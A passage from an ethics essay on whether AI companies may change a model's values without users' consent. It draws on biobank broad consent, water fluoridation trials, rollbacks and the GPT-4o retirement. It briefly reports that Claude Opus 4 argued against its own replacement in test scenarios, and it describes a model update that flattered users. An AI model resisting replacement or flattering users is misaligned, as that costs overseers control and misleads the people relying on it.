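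The defense does better on voluntariness, at least at first, because users can object by leaving. David Hume ridiculed the idea that a poor peasant consents to a government by staying in the country, comparing him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep who can leave only by jumping into the sea. An AI user is much freer, since several companies offer capable assistants, some at no charge, and switching takes a minute. A take-it-or-leave-it offer isn't coercion either. If it were, nobody could freely buy a train ticket.

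It does less well later, when the assistant may hold years of a person's history or an employer may have chosen the assistant for the whole staff. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, Anthropic's customers have a legal right to take their data to another provider, but they must first give two months' written notice. Some lonely people come to rely on a chatbot for company, and leaving may feel to them like losing a friend. Changes to the assistant can also make people less inclined to leave. Flattery might do this, since people in the quarrel experiments trusted the flattering model more.

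A user who leaves over a model's new values also hasn't withdrawn from such changes, because they move to a competitor's model, whose values may change the following week.

### People who never clicked

Only the daughter accepted the terms, but ChatGPT's advice may also affect her mother. Google states that its terms create no legal rights for third parties. OpenAI forbids users to rely on output about a person for important decisions about that person, including medical and housing decisions. Read literally, this means the daughter breaks her contract if she uses ChatGPT's advice to decide where her mother should live. The clause may protect OpenAI in court, but it doesn't protect the mother if her daughter hasn't read it.

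Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who don't use its products and has described the rights they may have over their personal data. The company thus recognizes that its models affect these people, at least where their data is involved.

Nobody seems to need the mother's consent. She has no veto over what her daughter hears from a friend or reads in a magazine, and giving her one would be absurd. But a defender who argues this way can no longer use consent to justify what happens to her. If a value change leads thousands of families to overrule an elderly parent, the families' acceptance of the terms can't excuse the harm to the parents.

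### Broad consent in biobanks

Asking users to approve each value change would solve little. Reviewing fifty changes a year at two minutes each would take every user an hour and forty minutes, and the NameDrop experiments suggest that most people would click through without reading. Medical researchers have faced a similar problem with biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for studies that nobody has thought of yet.

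Many biobanks use broad consent, in which donors agree to a range of future research under a stated system of oversight instead of approving each study. Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 who agreed to health-related research in general. The biobank reviews researchers' applications and publishes the projects it approves. Donors can later end all contact, or also stop any new use of their samples and data.

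The revised Common Rule also permits broad consent for stored samples and data, but researchers have to describe the types of research that may follow. Unless they plan to tell donors about particular studies, researchers also have to warn donors that they won't hear the details and might have refused some of the studies if asked. These disclosures are much franker than a promise that a service will improve.

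Critics say that such consent is uninformed, because donors can't understand studies that don't exist yet. Defenders answer that donors understand the arrangement itself, including who will decide, within what limits, and how to withdraw. Faden and Beauchamp's account is compatible with this answer, since people can authorize a procedure without foreseeing every result, as they do when they give a relative power of attorney.

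Whether agreement counts as consent depends on how it was obtained. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe living in the Grand Canyon, who understood that it was for research on diabetes. The consent form referred more broadly to behavioral and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university paid $700,000 and returned the remaining blood. The later studies physically hurt nobody, but the donors objected to what the research meant, which they could not have weighed from a form about disorders.

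### What an AI company would have to offer

Terms of service resemble broad consent in that people agree in advance to changes they can't foresee. But the resemblance is superficial unless the company at least asks about value changes separately, in a few plain sentences, and states their limits. For example, it could reserve the right to adjust how the model weighs independence against safety, but promise never to make it favor a political party and to ask users again before the model starts bringing up assisted dying unprompted.

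A reviewer outside the company's chain of command, such as an expert committee or a body that represents users, would have to examine each proposed change and be able to refuse it. The company would also have to publish every value change, including edits to standing instructions, much as a biobank lists its approved studies. Otherwise, users couldn't tell whether the company was keeping to the limits they had accepted.

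Letting users withdraw consent would be the most expensive part. A biobank can stop using one donor's blood with little effect on anyone else, but an AI company would have to keep an earlier version running for people who refuse the new one. Some earlier versions should be retired anyway, since nobody should have a right to keep a model that encourages delusions. Where reasonable people differ on values, a company could offer the old default as a setting for about a year. This would give many users a real choice, though the setting may not reproduce the old model exactly.

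Even then, the company would be asking for more than a biobank does. A study of stored blood normally does nothing to the donor, and its main risks are to privacy. Changing a model's values affects the advice people get while they are deciding what to do, and it may influence whether they later approve of the change. The overseers would therefore need evidence about effects on users, which a committee reviewing blood studies seldom needs about donors.

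Biobanks, like AI companies, affect people who never agreed to take part. A donor's DNA reveals facts about brothers and sisters who never signed anything. Biobanks don't collect consent from every relative, so protecting relatives falls largely to privacy rules and the people who enforce them. A committee reviewing a model's values could similarly protect the people users ask about by considering what happens to them. That would give them some protection, but it wouldn't mean they had consented.

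## Public-health measures taken without individual consent

Towns that add fluoride to their water don't ask each resident first. A company that can't show its users consented to a change in its AI model's values could argue that, like such a town, it doesn't always need individual consent. Whether this argument applies to AI models depends on why health officials sometimes act without consent and what they have to establish before they do.

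### Why officials can't always ask each person

A waterworks sends the same water to every house on its network, so it can't give fluoride to one household and withhold it from the next. Residents who object can buy bottled water or a reverse-osmosis filter, but they can't change the water they are supplied.

Food fortification has a different rationale, because people can take vitamins individually. Since 1998, US manufacturers have had to add folic acid to flour they sell as "enriched", because it prevents many cases of spina bifida, a defect of the spine. The defect forms within about four weeks of conception, before many women know they are pregnant, so pills offered at the first prenatal appointment usually come too late.

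Nurses give vaccines one person at a time, and anyone can refuse the injection. But vaccinated people also protect others, and nobody can divide up that protection. Suppose each person with measles would infect *R* others if nobody were immune. If a share *v* of people are immune, each case infects *R*(1 − *v*) others, and an outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1, which means

$$v > 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

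For measles, *R* is about 15, so about 93 percent of people need to be immune. One family's refusal hardly changes that percentage, but if one family in ten refuses, measles can spread to babies who are too young for the vaccine. Many US states therefore require children to be vaccinated before they start school.

Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002) argue in *Public Health Ethics* that many, perhaps most, public-health programs are public goods, which individuals and small groups can't provide well enough on their own. That gives governments a reason to act for everyone at once, but it doesn't determine how far they may go.

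### Five tests

Childress and colleagues propose five tests for a measure that overrides a moral claim, such as liberty or privacy, for the sake of public health: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification.

A measure is effective if it will probably protect health. Early in the AIDS epidemic, some people called for compulsory HIV screening of pregnant women, although doctors had no effective treatment to offer. Childress and colleagues think this proposal failed all five tests. Once doctors learned that the drug zidovudine could stop a mother from passing the virus to her baby, the case for some kind of screening became much stronger.

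A proportionate measure has probable benefits that outweigh all the burdens it places on people, including lost liberty. A measure is necessary if nothing less troubling would achieve the goal. For example, officials should offer tuberculosis patients incentives to finish their treatment before they consider detaining them. Officials need good reasons to think the alternatives would fail, but they don't have to try each one first. Some of the ten co-authors thought that even the word "necessity" was too strong.

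Even if a measure passes these tests, officials should choose the mildest version of it. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on a Massachusetts man who had refused a smallpox vaccination, and a fine infringes liberty less than a forced injection would. Finally, officials should justify the measure publicly, with reasons that the people it affects could in principle accept. Childress and colleagues also want officials to seek the public's views while still forming a policy.

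Applying these tests takes judgment. Choosing the mildest measure can be a mistake if several measures work better together. Fluoride toothpaste restricts nobody's liberty, but toothpaste and fluoridated water together may prevent more decay than toothpaste alone. A measure that passes the tests at one time can also fail them later. Fluoride toothpaste didn't go on sale across the United States until 1956, so a city that wanted to protect children's teeth in 1945 had fewer alternatives to treating the water.

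### Grand Rapids and Muskegon

In 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to fluoridate its water. A 1942 study by H. Trendley Dean of the US Public Health Service had given scientists good reason to expect a benefit. It covered 7,200 children in 21 cities and found that children tended to have fewer cavities where the water naturally contained more fluoride, up to about one milligram per liter, a level that seldom stained their teeth. Nobody yet knew whether added fluoride would work as well.

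According to the CDC's *Timeline for Community Water Fluoridation*, the City Commission of Grand Rapids, Michigan, voted for a pilot fluoridation project on 2 August 1944. In October the *Journal of the American Dental Association* published a warning against rushing. Engineers began adding sodium fluoride to the city's water on 25 January 1945, without asking each of its roughly 160,000 residents for consent.

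Researchers planned to compare Grand Rapids, which was adding fluoride to its water, with Muskegon, a city about 40 miles away that would keep its low-fluoride water. Dentists would examine schoolchildren in both cities every year for 15 years. For a baseline, they examined 28,614 children in Grand Rapids and 7,786 in Muskegon. The researchers also followed children in Aurora, Illinois, where the water naturally contained about as much fluoride as Grand Rapids was adding. The trial had a defined population, a fixed duration, a chosen outcome and a comparison group, all of which a universal release of an AI model usually lacks.

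Officials received complaints about sore gums and peeling enamel weeks before fluoridation began. Newspapers had wrongly reported that it would start in early January, according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute. A company that announces a new AI model could similarly mistake complaints prompted by the announcement for effects of the model.

By 1949, dentists were finding far fewer cavities among Grand Rapids children who were starting school. The Public Health Service and the American Dental Association endorsed fluoridation in June 1950. In July 1951, six and a half years into the comparison, Muskegon began fluoridating its own water, so researchers could no longer use it as the untreated city for measuring long-term effects. Dentists kept examining children in both cities, and by 1960 the rates of decay were about equal.

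Muskegon's decision is easy to defend, since its children were getting cavities that fluoride would probably have prevented. Other cities reasoned the same way. The number of Americans with fluoridated water rose from 1.5 million at the end of 1950 to 13.3 million at the end of 1952, seven years before the trial was due to finish. Because these cities did not wait for the results, any slow or unexpected harm would appear only after millions of people were already drinking the water. Dental examinations could not have detected an effect on children's intelligence, which many opponents of fluoridation now worry about.

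### Fluoridation since 2024

The benefit of water fluoridation seems to have shrunk. In *Water fluoridation for the prevention of dental caries*, Iheozor-Ejiofor, Walsh and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical studies. In studies conducted after 1975, the estimated difference in decay was about a quarter of a tooth per child, and the range of uncertainty included zero. Their summary, *Updated review*, concludes that fluoridation may slightly reduce decay in baby teeth, and that the benefit may be smaller than it was before fluoride toothpaste became common. Cochrane adds that the older findings may still apply where decay is very common and people can't easily get fluoride toothpaste. So the argument from necessity has weakened since 1945, but more in some places than in others.

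Opponents of water fluoridation petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2016 to ban it, and sued when the agency refused. On 24 September 2024, federal judge Edward Chen ruled for them and ordered the EPA to take regulatory action, according to ADA News' *ADA calls for EPA to appeal on fluoride*. Chen found an unreasonable risk to children's IQ at 0.7 milligrams per liter, the level US health officials have recommended since 2015. But he also wrote, according to Courthouse News, that he was not concluding with certainty that fluoridated water harms the public.

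An appeals court threw out the ruling on procedural grounds on 21 May 2026. In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges held that Chen had taken over the case from the two sides. He had put it on hold for a year and a half to wait for new studies and a federal scientific report, although both sides had agreed not to use that report at the first trial. The report, published in August 2024, linked fluoride levels above 1.5 milligrams per liter to lower IQ with moderate confidence, but found too little data to judge the effect of 0.7 milligrams per liter.

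The judges told Chen to decide the case again using only the evidence from the first trial. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Michael Connett, complained that this meant traveling "back in time to August 2020", according to E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*. Justice Elena Kagan gave the plaintiffs until 18 October 2026 to ask for a further appeal, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The EPA has begun its own toxicity assessment of fluoride, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*.

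Federal law leaves the decision to fluoridate water to the states. In 2025, Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation, and Florida followed later that year.

### Who can give permission for a community

*Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) makes 15 ethics recommendations for studies that randomly assign groups, such as schools, hospitals or towns, instead of individuals. Grand Rapids and Muskegon weren't assigned at random, but the trial there raised many of the same problems. People in a town can't easily avoid its water or an anti-smoking campaign on its radio stations, so a right to refuse would be of little use to them.

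Under the Ottawa Statement, a mayor or head teacher can't consent on behalf of the people in their town or school. One person may consent for another only if the other person can't decide and the one consenting knows their values well, and neither is usually true of a mayor and an adult resident. A mayor can give permission for the town to take part if the position carries the authority to make such decisions and residents recognize that authority. Researchers should get this permission if the trial could substantially affect the town's interests, but it doesn't replace any individual consent that the study requires.

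Much as under the Common Rule, an ethics committee can waive individual consent for a minimal-risk study that would not otherwise be feasible. A waiver for one part of a study doesn't extend to the rest. If the Grand Rapids trial began today, a committee might waive consent for fluoridating the water but still require parents to agree to the dental examinations. Weijer and colleagues encourage researchers to put up posters or hand out leaflets after a waiver, but don't count this as consent. They also reject assigning whole groups in the belief that this removes the need to ask anyone for consent.

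*Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 publications and found 24 gaps in the code that an update should consider. One arises when hospitals compare two policies on giving a sedative to all their heart-surgery patients. Some researchers say that patients can't avoid such a policy because it applies to the whole hospital, which would make a waiver of consent easier to justify. But a doctor still gives the drug to one patient at a time and could often ask for consent. An AI company that described a value change as a platform-wide policy would be making the same argument, though it could also ask its users for consent.

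Another gap concerns research bystanders, people who are affected by a study but don't count as participants. A trial that releases mosquitoes to fight dengue fever, for example, affects neighbors who never enrolled. The ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argues that such people are entitled to some protection. The 81-year-old mother whose daughter asks an AI model for advice is also a bystander.

It is hard to say who could give permission on behalf of a model's users. The company can change the model, but users haven't accepted it as their representative, and it would also be running the trial. A national government could plausibly speak for the users in its own country, but no one holds a comparable position for a billion users around the world.

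### A value change under the five tests

A company might want its model to stop flattering people, though many of them like it. The quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence that this would work, but they measured people's stated intentions to make amends, which are weaker evidence than Dean's data on the teeth of 7,200 children.

The change is probably a small burden for most users. But Childress and colleagues warn that protecting competent adults from informed choices that affect only themselves is very hard to justify. A man who knowingly wants praise for his poems is making such a choice. A quarrel involves somebody else, so the company has a better reason to interfere. This reason has limits, because nearly everything people do affects others a little, and officials can use that to make almost any interference look justified.

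Necessity is the hardest test for the company to pass. A waterworks can't send different water to different homes through the same pipes, but a company can give different models to different users, as it does in every A/B test, so it has to explain why users can't choose. It could borrow the argument for folic acid and say that the people who most need a frank answer are unlikely to ask for one, because flattery has convinced them that they are right. That is a good argument for making the less flattering model the default, but not for removing the alternative. People can likewise still buy flour without folic acid under the rule on enriched flour.

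A few values would not serve their purpose if each person could choose whether their AI followed them. Honesty in job references is the closest example to vaccination, because references are useful only if nearly all of them are honest.

The mildest version of the change would be a default that users can switch off, perhaps one that applies only to personal advice. Public justification would be the easiest test to pass, because the company could publish the planned change, give its reasons and ask for comments before it takes effect. A company fails this test if it edits a model's standing instructions in private, even if the edit is good.

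If the company instead wants its model to put an elderly parent's independence ahead of safety, the first test, effectiveness, is hard to apply. The change might lead to more falls but fewer parents living in care homes they dislike. Whether that counts as effective depends on which outcome matters more, and users disagree about that.

### How AI models differ from tap water

The two cases differ most in what people disagree about. Almost everyone wants children to have healthy teeth, and opponents of fluoridation mostly fear side effects or object to the means. People who disagree about independence and safety disagree about the goal itself, so better evidence may not lead them to agree.

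Public authority matters more when people disagree about goals, and AI companies have much less of it. Elected commissioners approved fluoridation in Grand Rapids, and voters could remove them. Calgary's council ended fluoridation in 2011, about 62 percent of voters chose in 2021 to bring it back, and the city resumed it in 2025. Childress and colleagues acknowledge that private groups often have more freedom than governments because they don't have to justify themselves to the whole political community. A charity can hand out fluoride toothpaste without a vote, but people can see what they are being offered and decline it.

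Officials can also measure fluoride and adjust it. In 1962 they recommended 0.7 to 1.2 milligrams per liter, depending on the local climate, because people drink more water where it is hot. Values have no such unit, though a company can count how often its model flatters people in tests, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. This is like measuring the concentration of fluoride in the water, and it doesn't show how much each person takes in. Someone who asks only about spreadsheets gets almost no moral advice, while a lonely person who talks to the model for hours may get a great deal. People still argue about fluoride even though they can measure the dose, so arguments about values are likely to last at least as long.

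A city that fluoridates its water earns nothing from its residents' healthier teeth, whereas an AI company can profit from a change to its model's values that makes people use the product more. Profit alone doesn't make a measure wrong. Vaccine makers profit too, but regulators decide whether a vaccine is safe, and governments decide whether to require it. An AI company that profits from changing its model's values usually also decides whether the change is effective and necessary.

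The company's best point is that people who know about a value change can switch assistants, while a family that wants to avoid fluoride has to keep buying bottled water or filters. But the ease of switching also weakens the company's case for skipping consent, because public-health officials skip it mainly where individual choice is impractical.

### Two conclusions from the same comparison

A defender of AI companies could point to the US Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, which lets the EPA require what makes water safe but not additives meant to improve people's health. Nobody thinks a waterworks needs each customer's consent to remove lead. On this view, many changes to a model's values resemble removing lead more than adding fluoride. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, it removed something that was encouraging people's anger and impulsive plans. Asking 500 million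 users first would have prolonged the harm, and some who enjoyed the flattery were probably at risk from it. The goal was widely shared and users lost little, so the five tests support acting without individual consent. The defender can add that Grand Rapids began fluoridation before anyone was certain of the results, and that children would have lost teeth if the city had waited for certainty.

A critic can accept all of this and still hold the usual AI release to the standard set by Grand Rapids. The city held a vote, added a known amount of one substance, and joined a trial with a comparison city and 15 years of planned examinations. Even so, the country adopted fluoridation before the trial was over, and judges were still dealing with claims of harm in 2026. A company falls far short of the precedent it cites if it gives contested values to everyone on the same day, with no vote, comparison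 group or planned follow-up. It also lacks a waterworks' reason for giving everyone the same thing, which is that they share the same pipes.

The defender is right about plain harms and the critic about contested values, so much depends on who classifies each change. A company convinced that elderly parents should stay independent could call any advice to move them a contaminant, and one convinced of the opposite could say the same of advice to let them stay. Neither company should be the only judge of whether it is removing a plain harm, as with lead, or promoting a contested value, as with fluoride.

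## What can and cannot be undone

When OpenAI learned in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter people, it restored an earlier version in about a day. A rollback restores only the model, so a company that releases a value change without being sure it is an improvement can't count on a rollback to undo all the effects. Before the rollback, the new values may have changed what users believe and do, the norms and institutions around them, and the text on which companies train later models.

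### The model itself

A company stores a trained model as weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can run the model again for as long as it keeps them. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights costs little, but the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, so Anthropic still retires old ones. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder reports that the company kept this model available as an exception because it was popular, but has not promised to do the same for later models.

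The answers users get depend on the model's weights, its standing instructions, safety filters and any program that chooses which model replies. A company that wants the old values back may have to restore all of these, not just the weights.

A model might also resist being replaced, so a company can't rely on being able to reverse a change to the model's values. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement, especially by a model with different values, and sometimes behaved in worrying ways when the test left it no other option. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for preserving old models.

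### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a company that releases models this way.

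If the developer regrets how its model weighs independence against family duty, it can publish a corrected version, but only people who install it will benefit. A care-advice app may keep using the old weights for years without its users knowing. Other people will have retrained their copies, which can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new training data are harmless. Because copies also cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing the misuse of open models as a shared international interest.

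No company can take away a model that people have already downloaded, so those who prefer its values to a newer model's can keep using it. It may still lose most of its users, because the largest open models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run, and many people will move to newer ones.

### Beliefs and decisions

After a rollback, users stop getting the new answers but still remember the ones they got. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with expert debaters, most of the models' effect on participants' attitudes had faded by a follow-up survey five to ten months later. If changed opinions were the only result, waiting would undo much of the damage.

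Telling people about the mistake should help too, though corrections often work only partly. In experiments published in 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire. Participants were first told that paint and gas cylinders in a closet had caused it, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire. If a company wrote to everyone who had asked a flawed version of its model about elderly parents, some users would probably change their minds while others would still half-believe the advice.

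Decisions are harder to undo than opinions. If the 81-year-old mother has sold her home and moved into care, she won't get the home back even if the opinion behind the decision fades and someone emails an apology. Other decisions, such as which alarm pendant to buy, are easy to revisit, so the harm that remains after a rollback depends heavily on what people were asking about.

### Norms and institutions

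A change in a norm can outlast the rule that caused it. In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of ten day-care centers in Haifa, six of which began fining parents who picked up their children late. Lateness at those centers roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw the extra time as something they could buy. The centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed at the higher level for the few weeks that the researchers kept watching.

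If employers have learned to discount a model's inflated job references, a rollback can make the references accurate overnight, but every candidate will seem worse than they are until employers notice the change. Employers would probably adjust within a few hiring rounds, since they can compare the references with the people they hire.

Buildings and jobs take time to replace. If a model steered families away from care homes for several years, some homes might close, and recommending them again later would not reopen them. No study has traced such a change to an AI model's values. The effects researchers have measured on individual users are mostly too small and short-lived to make one likely after a few weeks, but it is a more serious possibility if the values stay in place for years.

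### The record that trains later models

People publish text that AI models write, and developers later train new models on it. A value that a company has withdrawn could therefore reappear in a later model.

On the open web, the text from a short release may be too diluted to matter much. Suppose a model writes 5 percent of all new text about caring for parents during the month before it is rolled back. If a developer later trains on ten years of such text, produced at a steady rate, about 0.04 percent of it will have come from the model (5 percent of one month out of 120). If the release had lasted five years, the share would be 2.5 percent.

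A flawed model's influence is more concentrated in its developer's own records than on the web. If the developer trains its next model on ratings or conversations collected while the flawed one was running, the new model may learn what people liked about the old one. The developer can delete those records if it knows which version produced them. Nobody can clean the web as thoroughly. Tse and colleagues note that users of open-weight models can remove any label identifying text as AI-written. A developer could exclude everything published after a certain date, but its model would then know less about recent events.

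Reading the training text for signs of the unwanted value may not be enough either. In a 2025 paper, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named owls as its favorite animal much more often after this training, although the lists contained no reference to owls. The preference carried over only when the two models had started from the same or a closely matched base model, so this is mainly a risk for companies that train on output from their own models.

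### Collingridge's control dilemma

Waiting for evidence before making a change would avoid many of these problems, but much of the evidence comes only from use. The British technology scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

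Leaded petrol followed this pattern. In the 1920s refiners could have chosen another additive. By the time researchers had good evidence that lead harmed children, refineries and car engines depended on it, and the United States took from the 1970s until 1996 to remove it from road fuel. People knew too little in the early decades partly because of how research was organized. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's complaint that one leading expert had dominated the field and that officials had based a mistaken safety threshold on his findings. AI companies hold most of the data on how people use their models, so outsiders may again depend on a few experts.

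Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Rapid adoption makes waiting riskier. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that AI systems may become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly.

The dilemma fits AI assistants as a whole better than it fits a single value change. Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology were long construction times, large units, heavy investment and dependence on specialized infrastructure, all of which apply to a nuclear power station. None of them apply to a sentence in a model's standing instructions, which a company can delete years later as easily as on the first day. The difficulty comes from what people have built around the model's answers by then.

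*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma hopeless. He advised decision-makers to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Both cost money. Small power stations give up some economies of scale, and a company that keeps old models running has to pay for the computers.

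Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, compares two ways to deal with a new technology's uncertain effects. One is to anticipate the effects before introducing the technology, though this leaves surprises and can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios. The other is to introduce the technology gradually and improve it as its effects appear, an approach van de Poel traces to Dewey, Popper and Lindblom. Gradual introduction works only if the effects appear while few people are exposed. For example, a six-week trial won't detect a family's regret about a care home decision if that regret takes five years to develop.

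### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

A model can also become hard to withdraw because people rely on it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Within days, paying users could choose GPT-4o again.

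*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. One person wished for "a chance to say goodbye". Another, who had used the model as a creative partner, called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning and asked for the option to use it again.

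Many users also objected to having no choice. Of the 31 posts in Lai's sample that used the strongest language about coercion, such as "forced" or "imposed", about half (16) also made claims about rights or consent, compared with about 15 percent of the rest. Although 31 posts is a small number, the difference suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change.

After GPT-4o returned, users who selected it didn't always get it. In late September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The restoration was therefore only partial for people who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations.

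On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model earlier because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. According to the company, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and more settings for tone, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some people. Among 800 million users, 0.1 percent would be 800,000 people, and users without a subscription couldn't choose GPT-4o.

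Users protested again despite two weeks' notice. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and posting peaked around the February retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28 percent argued that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, slightly more than the 42 percent that called for access to GPT-4o. An AI model sorted the posts into these categories, and Wu's checks of its work are still preliminary.

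People who moved to GPT-5.1 soon had to move again, because OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own programs, but OpenAI plans to shut down the last general-purpose versions on 14 January 2027, along with any that customers have adapted.

Some GPT-4o supporters now want a form of access that OpenAI can't withdraw. On 7 October 2026 one of them proposed that the company publish the model's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. Publishing the weights would protect people who rely on the model, but it would also make the model's faults permanent.

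VentureBeat reports a critic's view that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement. This may be true of some users, but their loss is still real. Doctors who want a patient to stop taking a sedative usually reduce the dose gradually, because stopping suddenly can do harm even when the drug was a mistake. Dependence on a model is likewise a reason to withdraw it carefully, and perhaps to help people move to another model, but not to keep it forever.

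The posts are good evidence that withdrawing a model can hurt people who rely on it, but not of how many it hurts or how badly. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. Neither Lai nor Wu measured users' health or work before and after the withdrawals.

### The value of being able to go back

A simple example gives an estimate of how much reversibility matters. Suppose a change to a model's values has a 90 percent chance of being good and a 10 percent chance of being bad. A good change gives each user who has it 2 points of benefit per period, and a bad one does each of them 10 points of harm per period. The old model scores zero. There are two periods, and everyone learns at the end of the first whether the change is good or bad.

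If the company releases the change to everyone, the expected result per user in the first period is

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 0.8$$

If the company can reverse the change, it keeps a good one for the second period and withdraws a bad one, so the expected value of the second period is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Adding the 0.8 from the first period gives a total of 2.6.

If the company first tries the change on 1 percent of users, the first period contributes only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 per user, averaged over everyone. In the second period the company releases the change to everyone if it is good and drops it if it is bad, which again gives 1.8. The total is about 1.81.

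Now suppose that nobody who has received the change can go back. A release to everyone yields 0.8 in each period, for a total of 1.6. After a trial, a bad change continues to harm only the 1 percent who already have it, which subtracts 0.1 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.01. The trial's total is 0.008 + 1.8 − 0.01, or about 1.80.

| | Release to everyone | Trial on 1 percent first |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 2.6 | 1.81 |
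| Irreversible | 1.6 | 1.80 |

The trial is worse when the change is reversible, because 99 percent of users wait a period for something that will probably help them. If the change can't be reversed, the trial is better because the company can learn whether it helps before deciding for those users. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed a similar case in 1974, the irreversible development of wild land.

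Most value changes lie between the two rows, because a rollback removes some of the harm and leaves the rest. Let *k* be the share of a bad change's harm that continues after a rollback, and let *m* be the number of later periods. A full release gains 0.792 over the trial in the first period. In each later period, the remaining harm costs the full release *k* points and the trial 0.01*k*, so the trial gains 0.99*k*. The trial is therefore better when

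$$0.99\,k\,m > 0.792, \quad \text{or} \quad k\,m > 0.8$$

With one later period, the trial is the better choice only if more than 80 percent of the harm continues, but with nine later periods, about 9 percent is enough. So a company that can restore its old model within a day may still have good reason to start with a trial if the model's advice leads to lasting decisions. Any distress from the rollback strengthens that reason.

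The example also assumes that the company knows the odds and that five gains of 2 points make up for one loss of 10. Someone who gives priority to preventing serious harm would deny the second assumption. Waiting does no harm in the example because the old model scores zero. If the old model were dangerous, a trial would do more harm than the table suggests.

The most important assumption is that the company learns the truth about the change after one period, even when only 1 percent of users have the change. If the company learned nothing, it would still expect a gain of 0.8 per period and would go ahead. A full release would then yield 1.6 and a trial about 0.81, whether or not the change was reversible, because the company would never learn that it should reverse it.

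Suppose instead that a trial detects a bad change with probability *q* and never raises a false alarm. In the irreversible case, the trial yields 0.808 + 0.99*q*, which exceeds 1.6 only if the trial catches more than four in five bad changes (*q* > 0.8). OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 failed to catch one that users noticed within days. Detecting a bad change is even harder when the value is contested, because two people could watch the same families for years and disagree about whether the result was worth 2 points or −10.

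## What would show that a change was a moral improvement

People have to decide what counts as a good result before they can score a value change at 2 points or −10. If a model that prioritizes elderly parents' independence leads to more of them living at home and more breaking their hips, counting the falls more carefully won't settle whether the change was an improvement.

### The objection that consequences need a standard

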